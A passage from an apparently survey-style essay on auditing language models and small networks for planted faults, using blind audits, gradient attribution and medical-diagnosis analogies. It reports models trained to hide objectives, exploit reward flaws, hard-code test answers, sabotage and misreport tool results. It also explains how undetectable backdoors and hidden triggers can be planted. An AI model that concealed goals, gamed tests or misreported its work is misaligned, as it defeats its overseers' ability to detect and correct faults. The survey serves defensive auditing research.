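The faulty networks' maps marked the tag fairly well, but so did many maps for healthy networks, which ignored the tag when making decisions. With plain gradients on dog breeds, the healthy network's maps were closer to the ideal than the faulty network's. An engineer who knew to look for the tag could easily have rejected a healthy network.

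An engineer who didn't know about the tag would probably look at images without it. On such images, maps from the faulty and healthy networks differed, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation. But no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, and two healthy networks trained with different seeds might also produce different maps. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it.

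Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw no explanation. The maps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group with a median below 3 had received the warning and used TCAV, which tests whether a network relies on a concept that the user names.

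*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Both papers study classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. A language model can produce an enormous range of replies, so an auditor has many more possible outputs to check.

### Blind audits of language models

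In a blind audit, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which used a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective.

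One technique from that study was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it has learned to hide when answering. This is a black-box technique because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box techniques use its weights or activations. Three teams succeeded, so a blind audit can work, but they all examined the same model, and the count alone doesn't show which tools mattered. Black-box access was not enough in another audit that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, where the models deliberately underperformed on tests.

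AuditBench compares tools more systematically. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each. One behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, closely resembles the tutoring chatbot's fault. They taught the behaviours through either example conversations or invented documents describing the model behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

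The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the audit 16 times for each model and tool. The table gives some of the overall success rates. "Automatic prompts" means that another language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool.

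| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatic prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with automatic prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the reply begins, with automatic prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

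The five white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (models that describe activations in plain language) and steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

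None of these tools scores components by their gradients, so the results are only indirect evidence about gradient methods. In models that cheat on coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and failed to identify the cheating. Gradient methods would probably have the same problem, because an auditor with a list of high-scoring components would also have to guess what behaviour they indicate.

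Internal tools sometimes helped. In one set of audits, the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 audits by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. But the agent found it in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used automatic prompts.

AuditBench can't measure specificity, because every model has a planted behaviour and the scoring doesn't penalise the agent for nine wrong guesses. Its models may also be unusually easy to audit, since narrow training on one behaviour tends to leave clear traces. Even so, on the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

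In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign controls. But the sabotaging models had not been trained in concealment, and two controls are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. An earlier agent, described in Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel.

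### Tracing bad replies to learned features

Attribution is more clearly useful once an auditor has some bad replies. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, used gradients to score the features of a sparse autoencoder. The team's earlier method compared a model's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked the features that had changed most. That method requires two closely related models, and a feature can change a lot without causing the bad behaviour.

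The newer method needs one model and pairs of replies to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable. For each token of the prompt, the score of a feature is:

−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the reply with respect to a. If g · d is −2 and the feature is 0.5 above its average, the score is 1.0, which means that returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 1.0 and make the reply less likely. The researchers average the scores over the prompt's tokens, subtract the score for the acceptable reply from the score for the bad one, and average the differences over all the pairs.

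They tried this on two models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had also become misaligned in other ways. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of replies for the first model and 148 pairs for the second. For each model, they tested the 100 highest-scoring features by steering. They suppressed each feature in the faulty model to see if its behaviour improved, and amplified it in a separate, well-behaved model to see if that model's behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the replies.

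In both cases, features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour more often than those chosen by comparing activations, and had a larger average effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compared these effects with those of random features, a control that many localisation studies lack. Suppressing a feature in the faulty model is the more relevant test for an auditor, because amplifying one in a healthy model shows only that the feature can cause the behaviour, not that it did so in the faulty model.

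Dupre la Tour and Mossing already knew about both faults, because they needed a set of bad replies to calculate any scores. They did find an unexpected connection between the faults. The same feature, associated with provocative and extreme language, ranked first in both models, and amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. An auditor could look for unreported faults by amplifying such a feature on many kinds of prompt and reading the replies, but the two case studies don't show how often this would succeed.

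Anthropic followed a similar order when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. According to its *System Card* (2026), an automated behavioural audit found that the model sometimes misreported the results of software tools. In one case, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, and the model said the tool had returned 491, which was the correct answer. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected a deliberate lie.

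They then computed an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output in a single transcript. The graph indicated that the model had computed 491 while processing the question and used that result instead of the tool's. Deception features became active after the model gave its answer, which suggests that it detected the discrepancy only afterwards. The behavioural audit had found the fault before attribution changed the explanation for it.

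Anthropic also used internal features to search for problems more directly. It chose features that represent concepts such as deception and distress, monitored them in a sample of training transcripts, and used Claude to filter the flagged transcripts. This method doesn't require a known bad reply, but someone still has to decide which concepts to monitor. The method also relies on activations, not gradients.

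Explanations from internal tools need testing too. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* describes a system that finds unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to discover what causes it. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript.

### An audit of small medical networks

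In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) ran an unusually complete test of an audit. They planted faults, included healthy networks and checked every claim. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a network's weights as text and asked it to find and repair any faults by reasoning about the numbers, without using gradients to locate them.

The networks screened requests for radiotherapy to the head and neck. Each took eight numbers, such as radiation doses and volumes of tissue, and decided whether to send the request to automated planning or escalate it to a specialist. A request had to be escalated if it broke any of four rules:

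- **Cap:** the dose required for the tumour area was above the maximum allowed there.
- **Mandible:** too much of the jawbone lay inside the area for its dose limit to be achievable.
- **Cord:** the dose limit for the spinal cord was lower than the patient's anatomy allowed.
- **Missing structure:** the request named a body part that was missing from the patient's file.

The main test used 21 networks with 433 parameters each. Nusrat and Nusrat planted faults in 18 of them through the training data. In the training data for 12 networks, one rule applied only when another rule also applied, so the network could ignore the first rule and still get every training case right. Three networks learned a spinal-cord threshold that was wrong by 3 gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose. Three more learned a hidden trigger, which sent requests with a missing structure to automated planning if the target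 volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

Claude received the rules and the weights, but no data, no tools and no hint about the type of fault. It had to decide whether the network followed the rules, describe any requests the network handled wrongly, and supply the smallest set of changes that would fix it. Nusrat and Nusrat tested Claude's answers on about 420,000 requests. They counted a fault as found only if Claude's verified claims covered at least half of the planted failures, and they set this criterion before reading the answers from the main test.

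The table compares weight reading with three other methods. In black-box testing, Claude saw the rules but not the weights, and could try up to 150 requests of its own. Testing against the protocol means running the network on a large set of requests and comparing its decisions with those of a program that applies the four rules.

| Planted fault | Reading the weights | Black-box testing | Simple weight statistic | Testing against the protocol |
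|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule ignored | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Threshold wrong by 3 Gy | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Claude therefore found 16 of 18 faults, a sensitivity of 89%. To check that it wasn't inferring the faults from the rules alone, Nusrat and Nusrat gave it the same instructions three times without any weights. Each time, it ranked the mandible rule as the most likely to fail and predicted the wrong kind of failure. With the weights, it correctly named the ignored rule in all nine networks that ignored one of the other three. A similar control would be useful in any audit by a language model, because the model may be able to predict the faults from the description alone.

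The faults were easy to see in the weights, though. When a network ignores a rule, the weights on that rule's inputs tend to be small, and a simple average was enough to find them. The wrong threshold was visible in a single neuron, which switches on at −10b/w Gy, where w is its weight on one input and b is a constant. If b is −0.26 and w is 1, the neuron switches on 2.6 Gy too late. Nusrat and Nusrat knew the types of fault when they chose these statistics, but Claude had to work out what to look for.

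### Clearing a healthy network

Claude was much less reliable on healthy networks. It examined five, including two from a pilot study. It cleared only two without being forced to answer, and a third when forced. It raised a false alarm on the fourth when forced, and never reached a verdict on the fifth. An auditor who accepted the false alarm and its two-parameter repair would have turned 2,018 correct decisions into wrong ones.

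Five networks are too few for a precise estimate of specificity, and a safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks, compared with one of 23 audits of networks with an ignored rule or a wrong threshold. Clearing a network is also harder than finding a fault, because the auditor has to rule out every possible fault instead of stopping once she has found one.

Four networks in the pilot study also had a fault that nobody had planted. They wrongly let requests through to automated planning 24% to 28% of the time when a missing structure was the only reason to escalate. Claude found the planted fault in all four networks but missed this one every time, even though the rule about missing structures was in its instructions. The pilot's set of typical requests didn't expose it either, because the networks handled every missing-structure request in that set correctly. This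 is the closest the study comes to a fault that nobody has described. It shows how an auditor can find a real fault and still be wrong to approve the network.

Testing against the protocol was far better at detecting faults. In 0.4 seconds, it separated all 18 faulty networks from the three healthy ones in the main test. On 399,528 requests, the trigger networks made 354 to 473 errors and the healthy networks made at most 3, even though the test left out the range of volumes that set off the trigger. It worked because a few lines of code could state the correct decision for every request. Nobody can write such a program for a tutoring chatbot, because although the auditor could test thousands of sums automatically, she has no complete rule for good advice about homework, friendships or medicine.

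### Repairs that failed in use

All 16 repairs of the faults Claude found worked in the main tests. Nusrat and Nusrat also tried random edits of the same size and number, which left an average error of 51% on the affected requests, so Claude's choice of edits mattered. They then compared Claude's repairs with those made by a script that was given the broken rule and by fine-tuning on 200,000 correctly labelled requests.

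| Repair | Networks repaired | Parameters changed | Correct decisions made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's edits | All 16 with a detected fault | 1 to 53, median 3 | None in 14 networks; 2 and 18 in the others |
| Script that knew the broken rule | All 18 | A few neurons | None in 12 networks; up to 5,074 in the others |
| Fine-tuning at a constant learning rate | All 18 | 378 to 431 | Median 32, up to 2,538 |
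| Fine-tuning on the original training schedule | All 18 | 432 or 433 | Median 3, up to 114 |

Fine-tuning took seconds and repaired the trigger networks too, without any diagnosis. It had the advantage of training data that included correct answers to the requests the faulty networks got wrong. Claude's edits were easier for a person to check, since most changed only a few numbers.

Several of Claude's edits failed when Nusrat and Nusrat ran the networks in 16-bit arithmetic, a format often used for speed. The largest number this format can hold is 65,504, and every edit that contained weights of 100,000 or more failed. In most of these networks, the final score became undefined for every request, and the network sent them all to automated planning. Accuracy fell to 24.8%, the share of requests that belonged there. The networks had passed their tests in ordinary arithmetic, so an auditor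 should retest a repaired model in the format its users will run.

It's hard to say how much of this would apply to a language model. Claude also repaired four larger networks, with 1,377 or 4,801 parameters, but all four had the same easily visible fault. Each weight takes about ten characters to write out, so a model with 8 billion weights would need a prompt of 80 billion characters. Nusrat and Nusrat also cite *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-6 Astra examined two copies of a language model with 270 million weights. It couldn't identify from the weights alone which copy had learned to agree with its user, a fault much like the tutoring chatbot's.

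### Triggers that no efficient search can find

Better tools might find more of the triggers that Claude missed, but some would still be impossible to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* for triggers that developers deliberately hide. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could build in a secret way to get any application approved, such as changing the last few digits of the amount.

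One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature check to the model so that the model changes its decision whenever an application contains a valid signature. This works with any model. If the signature scheme is secure, an auditor who can only submit applications has no practical way to find one that triggers the change. The proof covers only this kind of black-box audit, so an auditor who can examine the model's internals might still find the signature check.

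Another construction also withstands white-box audits. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method that starts from randomly chosen features of the data. The company follows the method exactly but picks the supposedly random numbers in a special way. Even given all the weights and training data, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. Gradients can be computed efficiently, so the proof also rules out detection by gradient scores.

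This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The developer is malicious and controls the random numbers used in training.
- A mathematical problem known as continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe to be hard, has no efficient solution.
- The auditor has realistic limits on her computing power.
- The model comes from random Fourier features or, in a similar proof with a different hardness assumption, is a simple network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

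Large language models don't meet the last condition, so the white-box proof doesn't show that their triggers are undetectable. It does show that passing an inspection of the weights can't guarantee the absence of triggers in every kind of model. Retraining isn't dependable either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based triggers can survive further training by gradient descent. They suggest that the client could supply the random numbers or require proof that the developer chose them fairly.

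Developers and attackers who can plant a trigger only through the training labels have less power. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the model has to learn such a trigger from examples. An auditor with the same number of labelled examples could repeat the training and learn to recognise the trigger too, so an attacker can't make the trigger easy for the model to learn but practically impossible for the auditor. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights gave results consistent with this.

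Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger from examples, not discovering that one exists. The auditor would first need inputs that set it off, which Kaneko notes come in practice from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident.

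## How far does the comparison with medical diagnosis hold?

Doctors also have to identify causes they can't see directly, so several researchers describe the examination of AI models in medical terms. The best-known version is in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), where Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes for a "brain scan" for AI models that would probably find a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking. Developers would scan a model before and after trying to fix a problem, as a doctor uses MRI before and after prescribing a drug to see whether it is working.

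Amodei presented this as an aspiration. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He also thought it was too early to require such scans by law, because nobody knew what the law should ask companies to do.

The layers Pasichnyk selected by gradient turned out to be an average choice for retraining. He compares his procedure to a course of medical treatment. In his comparison, monitoring the network's training is like taking vital signs, computing gradient norms on errors is like an MRI, and explaining the errors is like a pathology report. Retraining the selected layers is the surgery, and checking the results is the follow-up.

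Two of these matches are loose. A pathologist examines a tissue sample, which provides evidence independent of the scan, but Pasichnyk based his explanations on the gradient norms and the appearance of the misclassified images, without a separate test. He also did the follow-up on the same 10,000 test images whose errors he had used to choose the layers. He has not tried the procedure on a large language model.

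In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) takes the comparison furthest, proposing a discipline with 15 branches, from model anatomy to prevention. Jeong compares current interpretability research to the anatomy in Vesalius's 1543 atlas of the human body. A doctor can't distinguish hepatitis from cirrhosis just by knowing where the liver is. The argument depends only on engineers and doctors both having to judge a complex system from partial evidence, not on models being alive.

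### What Jeong has built

Jeong's working tool is Neural MRI, open-source software with five modes named after types of medical scan.

| Mode | What it examines |
|---|---|
| T1 | The model's layout, such as its layers and attention heads |
| T2 | Statistics of the weights, such as layers where they hardly vary |
| fMRI | Activations on a particular prompt |
| DTI | The effect of corrupting activations, measured by causal tracing |
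| FLAIR | Anomalies, such as very diffuse attention or neighbouring layers with almost identical outputs |

As Jeong describes them, none of these modes uses gradient scores, so the tool is evidence about the medical comparison more than about gradient methods.

Jeong tried it in four cases, mainly with the prompt "The capital of France is". The first scanned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to establish what a healthy model looks like. The second compared Gemma with models from the Llama and Qwen families and found that each distributed its activity differently. In the third, Jeong changed each of ten parts of Gemma in three ways, by disabling, doubling or averaging it. None of these 30 changes altered Gemma's most likely next word, which Jeong interprets as robustness. But that word was "a", a generic continuation that many parts of a model could produce.

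The fourth case compared each model with a version trained to follow instructions. A failure here means that interfering with one part changed the most likely next word.

| Model family | Most likely word, before → after | Its probability, before → after | Failures, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | "a" → "Paris" | 20.7% → 20.2% | 0 of 30 → 8 of 24 |
| Llama | "Paris" → "Paris" | 24.4% → 69.8% | 4 of 24 → 2 of 24 |
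| Qwen | "Paris" → "Paris" | 45.1% → 51.1% | 3 of 24 → 3 of 24 |

Jeong concludes that a scan can predict the effect of instruction training. On this account, training builds a fragile circuit if the model has none for the task, strengthens a weak circuit, and leaves a strong one unchanged. But Jeong gives each of the three model families its own explanation, fitted after the results were known. A convincing test would be to predict the effect on a fourth family before training it.

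Another result is more solid: in both Llama and Qwen, the part whose removal did the most damage was the same before and after training, and the damage was almost the same size. This part was feed-forward in Llama and attention in Qwen, the same type that had dominated each model's earlier scans. Some agreement was to be expected, though, because both tests measure the effect of interfering with that part.

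None of the models had a known fault, so the cases can't provide a sensitivity or a specificity. Jeong is frank about this and writes that Neural MRI "cannot diagnose a model". A diagnosis would need five kinds of information, and Jeong reports very different progress on them:

- **The model's internals:** Neural MRI works.
- **Its behaviour:** Jeong has designed a test of traits such as compliance and resilience, but hasn't validated it at scale.
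- **Its instructions and surroundings, how these interact with the model, and how everything changes over time:** all three remain conceptual.

The proposed system for choosing treatments is entirely theoretical. Jeong has also written diagnostic criteria for five syndromes but has applied them to only one case report.

### What an auditor can borrow

Doctors distinguish a symptom from its cause, and the cause from its treatment. The auditor of the tutoring chatbot went directly from the symptom, agreement with wrong sums, to treating layer 15. She never checked the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot. If those instructions said "always encourage the child", editing them might have fixed the problem without changing the weights. Jeong points out that bad instructions and bad weights can produce the same harmful output, and that no systematic tool yet distinguishes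 them.

Medicine also separates a disease from an unusual response to stress. A cardiologist who sees an irregular heartbeat during a treadmill test doesn't diagnose heart disease from that alone. Mistral 7B behaved so erratically in a simulation where AI agents competed to survive that Jeong first mistakenly classified it as having a disorder. Jeong later reclassified the behaviour as a trait, to be noted as a possible weakness until someone observes it in ordinary use. An auditor who provokes a bad reply with a contrived prompt should be equally careful about calling it a disorder.

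A medical test also needs a reference standard, an independent and more trustworthy way of finding out who has the disease. For a lump on a scan, this might be a biopsy. Researchers can then calculate the test's error rates and follow patients to see whether the test helped them. For a language model, the closest equivalent to a biopsy is a fault that researchers planted in it.

### Six levels of evidence

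*The Efficacy of Diagnostic Imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) sets out six levels of evidence for judging a scan, from the quality of the image to the benefit to society. A scan can be excellent at one level and useless at another. The table applies these levels to attribution methods.

| Level | Question about a scan | Question about attribution | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Is the image clear and repeatable? | Do the scores match patching and stay the same on new prompts? | Many studies, with mixed results |
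| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Does it distinguish sick people from healthy ones? | Do the scores distinguish faulty models from healthy ones? | Very little for language models; poor results for unknown shortcuts in image classifiers |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does it change the doctor's diagnosis? | Do the scores change the auditor's explanation? | Individual cases, such as Claude Opus 4.6's misreported tool result |
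| 4. Treatment | Does it change the treatment? | Do the scores lead to a better repair? | Mixed: MINT's scores helped on related prompts, but Pasichnyk's selection was average |
| 5. Patient outcome | Are patients better off? | Do users get fewer harmful replies? | No direct test |
| 6. Society | Is the benefit worth the cost? | Is the audit worth the cost? | No direct test |

Success at one level is usually necessary for success at the next but doesn't guarantee it. A clearer image may leave the diagnosis unchanged, and a new diagnosis may lead to the same treatment. Most research on gradient scores is at level 1. For example, Hanna and colleagues showed that EAP-IG's circuits reproduce a model's behaviour better than EAP's, which is comparable to producing a clearer image. They didn't test whether anyone could use the circuits to recognise a faulty model.

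IRepair's results are difficult to place on this scale because they resemble those of a drug trial more than those of a test of a diagnostic scan. Toxicity fell after repair, which would benefit users if it also holds outside the laboratory. But a drug can work even when the diagnosis is wrong, so the fall in toxicity does not by itself show that IRepair correctly located the cause.

### How many flags would be right?

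Suppose an auditor applies a checkup for one fault to 1,000 models, and the checkup has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The share of flagged models that have the fault, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common the fault is among the 1,000.

| | If 10% of models are faulty | If 1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy models flagged | 180 of 900 | 198 of 990 |
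| Flags that are right | 90 of 270, or 1 in 3 | 9 of 207, or 1 in 23 |
| Cleared models that are faulty | 10 of 730 | 1 of 793 |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. When the fault is rare, healthy models outnumber faulty ones so heavily that even a modest error rate on healthy models produces most of the flags. If 1% of models are faulty, the specificity would have to be about 99.1% for half the flags to be right.

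A quicker way to do the calculation is with the positive likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate:

0.90 / (1 − 0.80) = 4.5

A flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 4.5. If 1% of models are faulty, the odds rise from 1:99 to 4.5:99, which is a probability of 1 in 23.

Doctors use signs that are no stronger than this. On an MRI of the spine, a small bright spot in a disc may indicate that the disc is the source of a patient's pain. *Diagnostic evidence in suspected discogenic low back pain* cites a 2024 analysis of 25 studies that gave this sign a sensitivity of 49%, a specificity of 89% and a positive likelihood ratio of 4.52. Finding the spot is therefore about as informative as a flag from the invented checkup. Not finding it is much less informative than a clear result from the checkup, because it multiplies the odds by 0.58 rather than 0.125.

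Repeating the test helps only if the second result can be wrong for different reasons. If the errors were independent, a second flag would raise the predictive value from 1 in 23 to about 1 in 6. But rerunning the same gradient analysis on the same prompts will mostly repeat the original errors.

The calculation matters most for the kind of checkup Amodei has in mind, which would screen models for many problems that nobody has reported. Suppose the checkup had 20 tests, each for a different fault and each with a specificity of 80%, and the errors were independent. A model with none of the faults would pass all 20 tests only 1.2% of the time (0.8²⁰). With a specificity of 99% on each test, it would pass them all 82% of the time.

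The tutoring audit is different because the parents had already found the fault, so the auditor needs a scan only to find the cause. A false alarm in this case is a layer that looks abnormal but is unrelated to the fault they reported.

### Abnormal spines without pain

Such a finding can be misleading in cases of back pain. Brinjikji and colleagues (2015) reviewed 33 studies of spine scans in 3,110 people without symptoms. *The usage of a modified straight-leg raise neurodynamic test and hamstring flexibility* gives some of their results.

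| Finding in people without symptoms | At age 20 | At age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Disc degeneration | 37% | 96% |
| Disc bulge | 30% | 84% |
| Disc protrusion | 29% | 43% |
| Tear in the outer ring of a disc | 19% | 29% |

A doctor who scans an 80-year-old with back pain will almost certainly find a degenerated disc. The degeneration is real but is almost no evidence about the cause of the pain, even though the patient may well believe the two are connected. If every 80-year-old with back pain had a degenerated disc, the likelihood ratio would still be only 1/0.96, or 1.04, because 96% of those without back pain have one too.

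Younger people have such findings too. *Magnetic resonance imaging of the spine in a pediatric population* describes a study by Boden and colleagues of 67 adults who had never had back trouble, in which 20% of those under 60 had a herniated disc. The number of findings also depends on what the person reading the scan counts as abnormal. The same article reports abnormalities in 21% of children's neck scans, compared with 4.7% in an earlier study, and attributes the difference to a change in the neck's curve that appeared in most of its scans.

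The scans are still useful. In adults aged 50 or younger, bulging discs and some other findings are more common in people with back pain than in people without it, according to *Diagnostic evidence in suspected discogenic low back pain*. Doctors know which findings to take seriously because researchers also scanned people without back pain.

Few auditors of language models can make that comparison. If layer 15 has the highest gradient norm in the tutoring chatbot, it may also have the highest norm in a chatbot that corrects every wrong sum. Jeong's first case has the same problem. The automatic report marked one of the five scans of the healthy Gemma model as a "Warning" and two as "Notable", and Jeong explained all three as normal for that kind of model. A reader who hadn't been told the model was healthy could easily have taken them for symptoms.

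### Easy cases make a test look better

A test's sensitivity depends on which patients it is measured in. If researchers evaluate a test on severely ill patients and healthy volunteers, it will look more accurate than it is in a clinic, where many patients have mild disease or a different illness with similar symptoms. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in 1978, and doctors now call it spectrum bias.

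Suppose an audit method detects 95% of gross faults and 40% of subtle ones. If 90% of the faults in the validation study are gross, the measured sensitivity is about 90%. If developers catch most gross faults before release, so that only 20% of the faults in released models are gross, the same method has a sensitivity of 51% on those models, even though the validation study contained no error.

The evidence on language models is open to this criticism. The bit flips that Karamat and colleagues detected had reduced the models' performance to far below guessing, and AuditBench's narrow training may leave unusually clear traces. In the audit by Nusrat and Nusrat, Claude's high overall sensitivity depended on the mix of faults, because ignored rules were common and hidden triggers, which it mostly missed, were few.

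Specificity has the same weakness. The original model is an easy control, like a healthy volunteer. A harder control would be a model fine-tuned for some harmless purpose, since its internals would also have changed.

### The dead salmon

Brain imaging can also mislead. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional situations.

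The mistake was to test many places without allowing for the number of tests. Suppose the auditor calls a layer abnormal if a healthy layer would get a score that extreme only 5% of the time. With 24 healthy layers and independent scores, the chance of calling at least one abnormal is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. At 0.05/24, or about 0.2% per layer, the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%.

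*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the problem in a language model by running 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. Several patterns in the activations still correlate with whether a review is positive, at the usual 5% threshold. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations.

Other false findings survive the correction because they are much stronger than chance. In the paper, a simple classifier, called a probe, predicts from each layer's activations whether a review is positive. At every layer of trained BERT, the probe does far better than guessing, so a researcher might report that the whole model represents sentiment. But no layer of the trained model is statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies with random weights. Words such as "awful" already reveal a lot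 about a review, and random layers preserve some of that information.

Some results pass this comparison. Probes predict parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies. They also predict the latitude and longitude of places better from the final-layer activations of a small Pythia model than from copies whose transformer blocks have random weights.

These experiments test probes, which show what information is present, rather than gradient scores. But both methods should be checked by running the whole analysis on a system that can't contain what it is meant to find. A random network is too weak a control for an auditor because it can't do sums or hold a conversation, so almost any score from the chatbot will look different. Her equivalent of the dead salmon should be a healthy chatbot that handles wrong sums properly.

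The paper also mentions reverse inference, the mistake of deducing a mental process from activity in a brain region that is involved in several. Anthropic's researchers were tempted to make the same mistake with Claude Opus 4.6, when deception features were active during an honest calculation and made it look like a deliberate lie.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards the statistical errors as the easier part of the problem to fix. Correcting for multiple tests can't settle which of two components caused a reply if either alone would have been enough. In that case, the paper recommends reporting both possibilities or finding an intervention that distinguishes them.

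### Why a model is a difficult patient

A surgeon can expect to find the liver in much the same place in every patient, but separately trained models may use different components for the same job. Models also have no obvious healthy population to serve as a baseline. Doctors can define normal blood pressure because they have measured it in huge numbers of people, whereas there are far fewer large language models, their designs keep changing, and nobody has certified any of them as free of faults.

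In Jeong's comparison of three models, the same scans support opposite diagnoses because there is no standard for normal activity. Llama's activity looks abnormally concentrated in its first layers if Gemma is the reference, while Gemma's looks wastefully spread out if Llama is.

Jeong proposes comparing a model with itself, for example before and after fine-tuning. This is a sensible way to check an update, but it can't reveal a fault that was there from the start. One of Jeong's two lists of criteria for a disorder requires the behaviour to differ from the model's own baseline, so a chatbot that had always agreed with wrong sums would not have a disorder. The other list avoids this problem because its criteria are whether the behaviour is widespread, inflexible and harmful, and whether it impairs the model's performance.

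Disease categories are unsettled too. Jeong would probably place the tutoring chatbot on a "Sycophancy-to-Subterfuge Spectrum", which runs from mild agreement with users to active deception. Research suggests that sycophancy comes in degrees. But if agreeing with a child and deceiving a supervisor depend on different mechanisms, the shared name would obscure the fact that a treatment for one may have no effect on the other.

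The most serious difference is that a developer can train a model against the test, whereas a tumour doesn't adapt to the scan. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until its scan looks normal, the model may learn to produce a normal scan while keeping the fault. In a footnote, Amodei compares interpretability to an exam that has to stay secret. He says developers should be very reluctant to train production models on its outputs, and warns that even consulting it too often during development gradually leaks the answers. This limits how often a developer can safely repeat Amodei's cycle of scan, treatment and new scan.

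Gradient scores can lose their independence even when nobody intends it. If the auditor trains the two-weight model until the probability of "yes" rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient norm falls from 1.03 to 0.02, whichever weight she changes. A second scan with the same score would therefore look clean after any successful training, even if she had trained the wrong part of the model.

### What doctors can't do

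In other respects, a model is much easier to examine than a person. Radiologists infer brain activity from blood flow, but an engineer with full access can read every weight and activation exactly. Researchers can also switch off any component and then restore it. Neural MRI does this by temporarily changing activations, so the scan leaves the weights unchanged.

Some controls are also easier to run on language models than in medicine. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several kinds of randomised comparison take no more than one forward pass. A medical researcher who wanted more healthy volunteers would have to recruit and scan them.

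Complete access has limits. An outside auditor gets it only if the developer agrees, and reading a number doesn't explain what it does.

The greatest advantage researchers have over doctors is that they can copy a model. To test whether a method detects a fault, they can make two copies of a chatbot, train one to agree with wrong dates, and give the other the same amount of harmless training. They then know which copy is faulty before anyone examines it, whereas a doctor can't give one of two identical twins a disease to test a scan. Researchers can also try ten different repairs on ten copies of the faulty model and delete the copies where the repair goes wrong.

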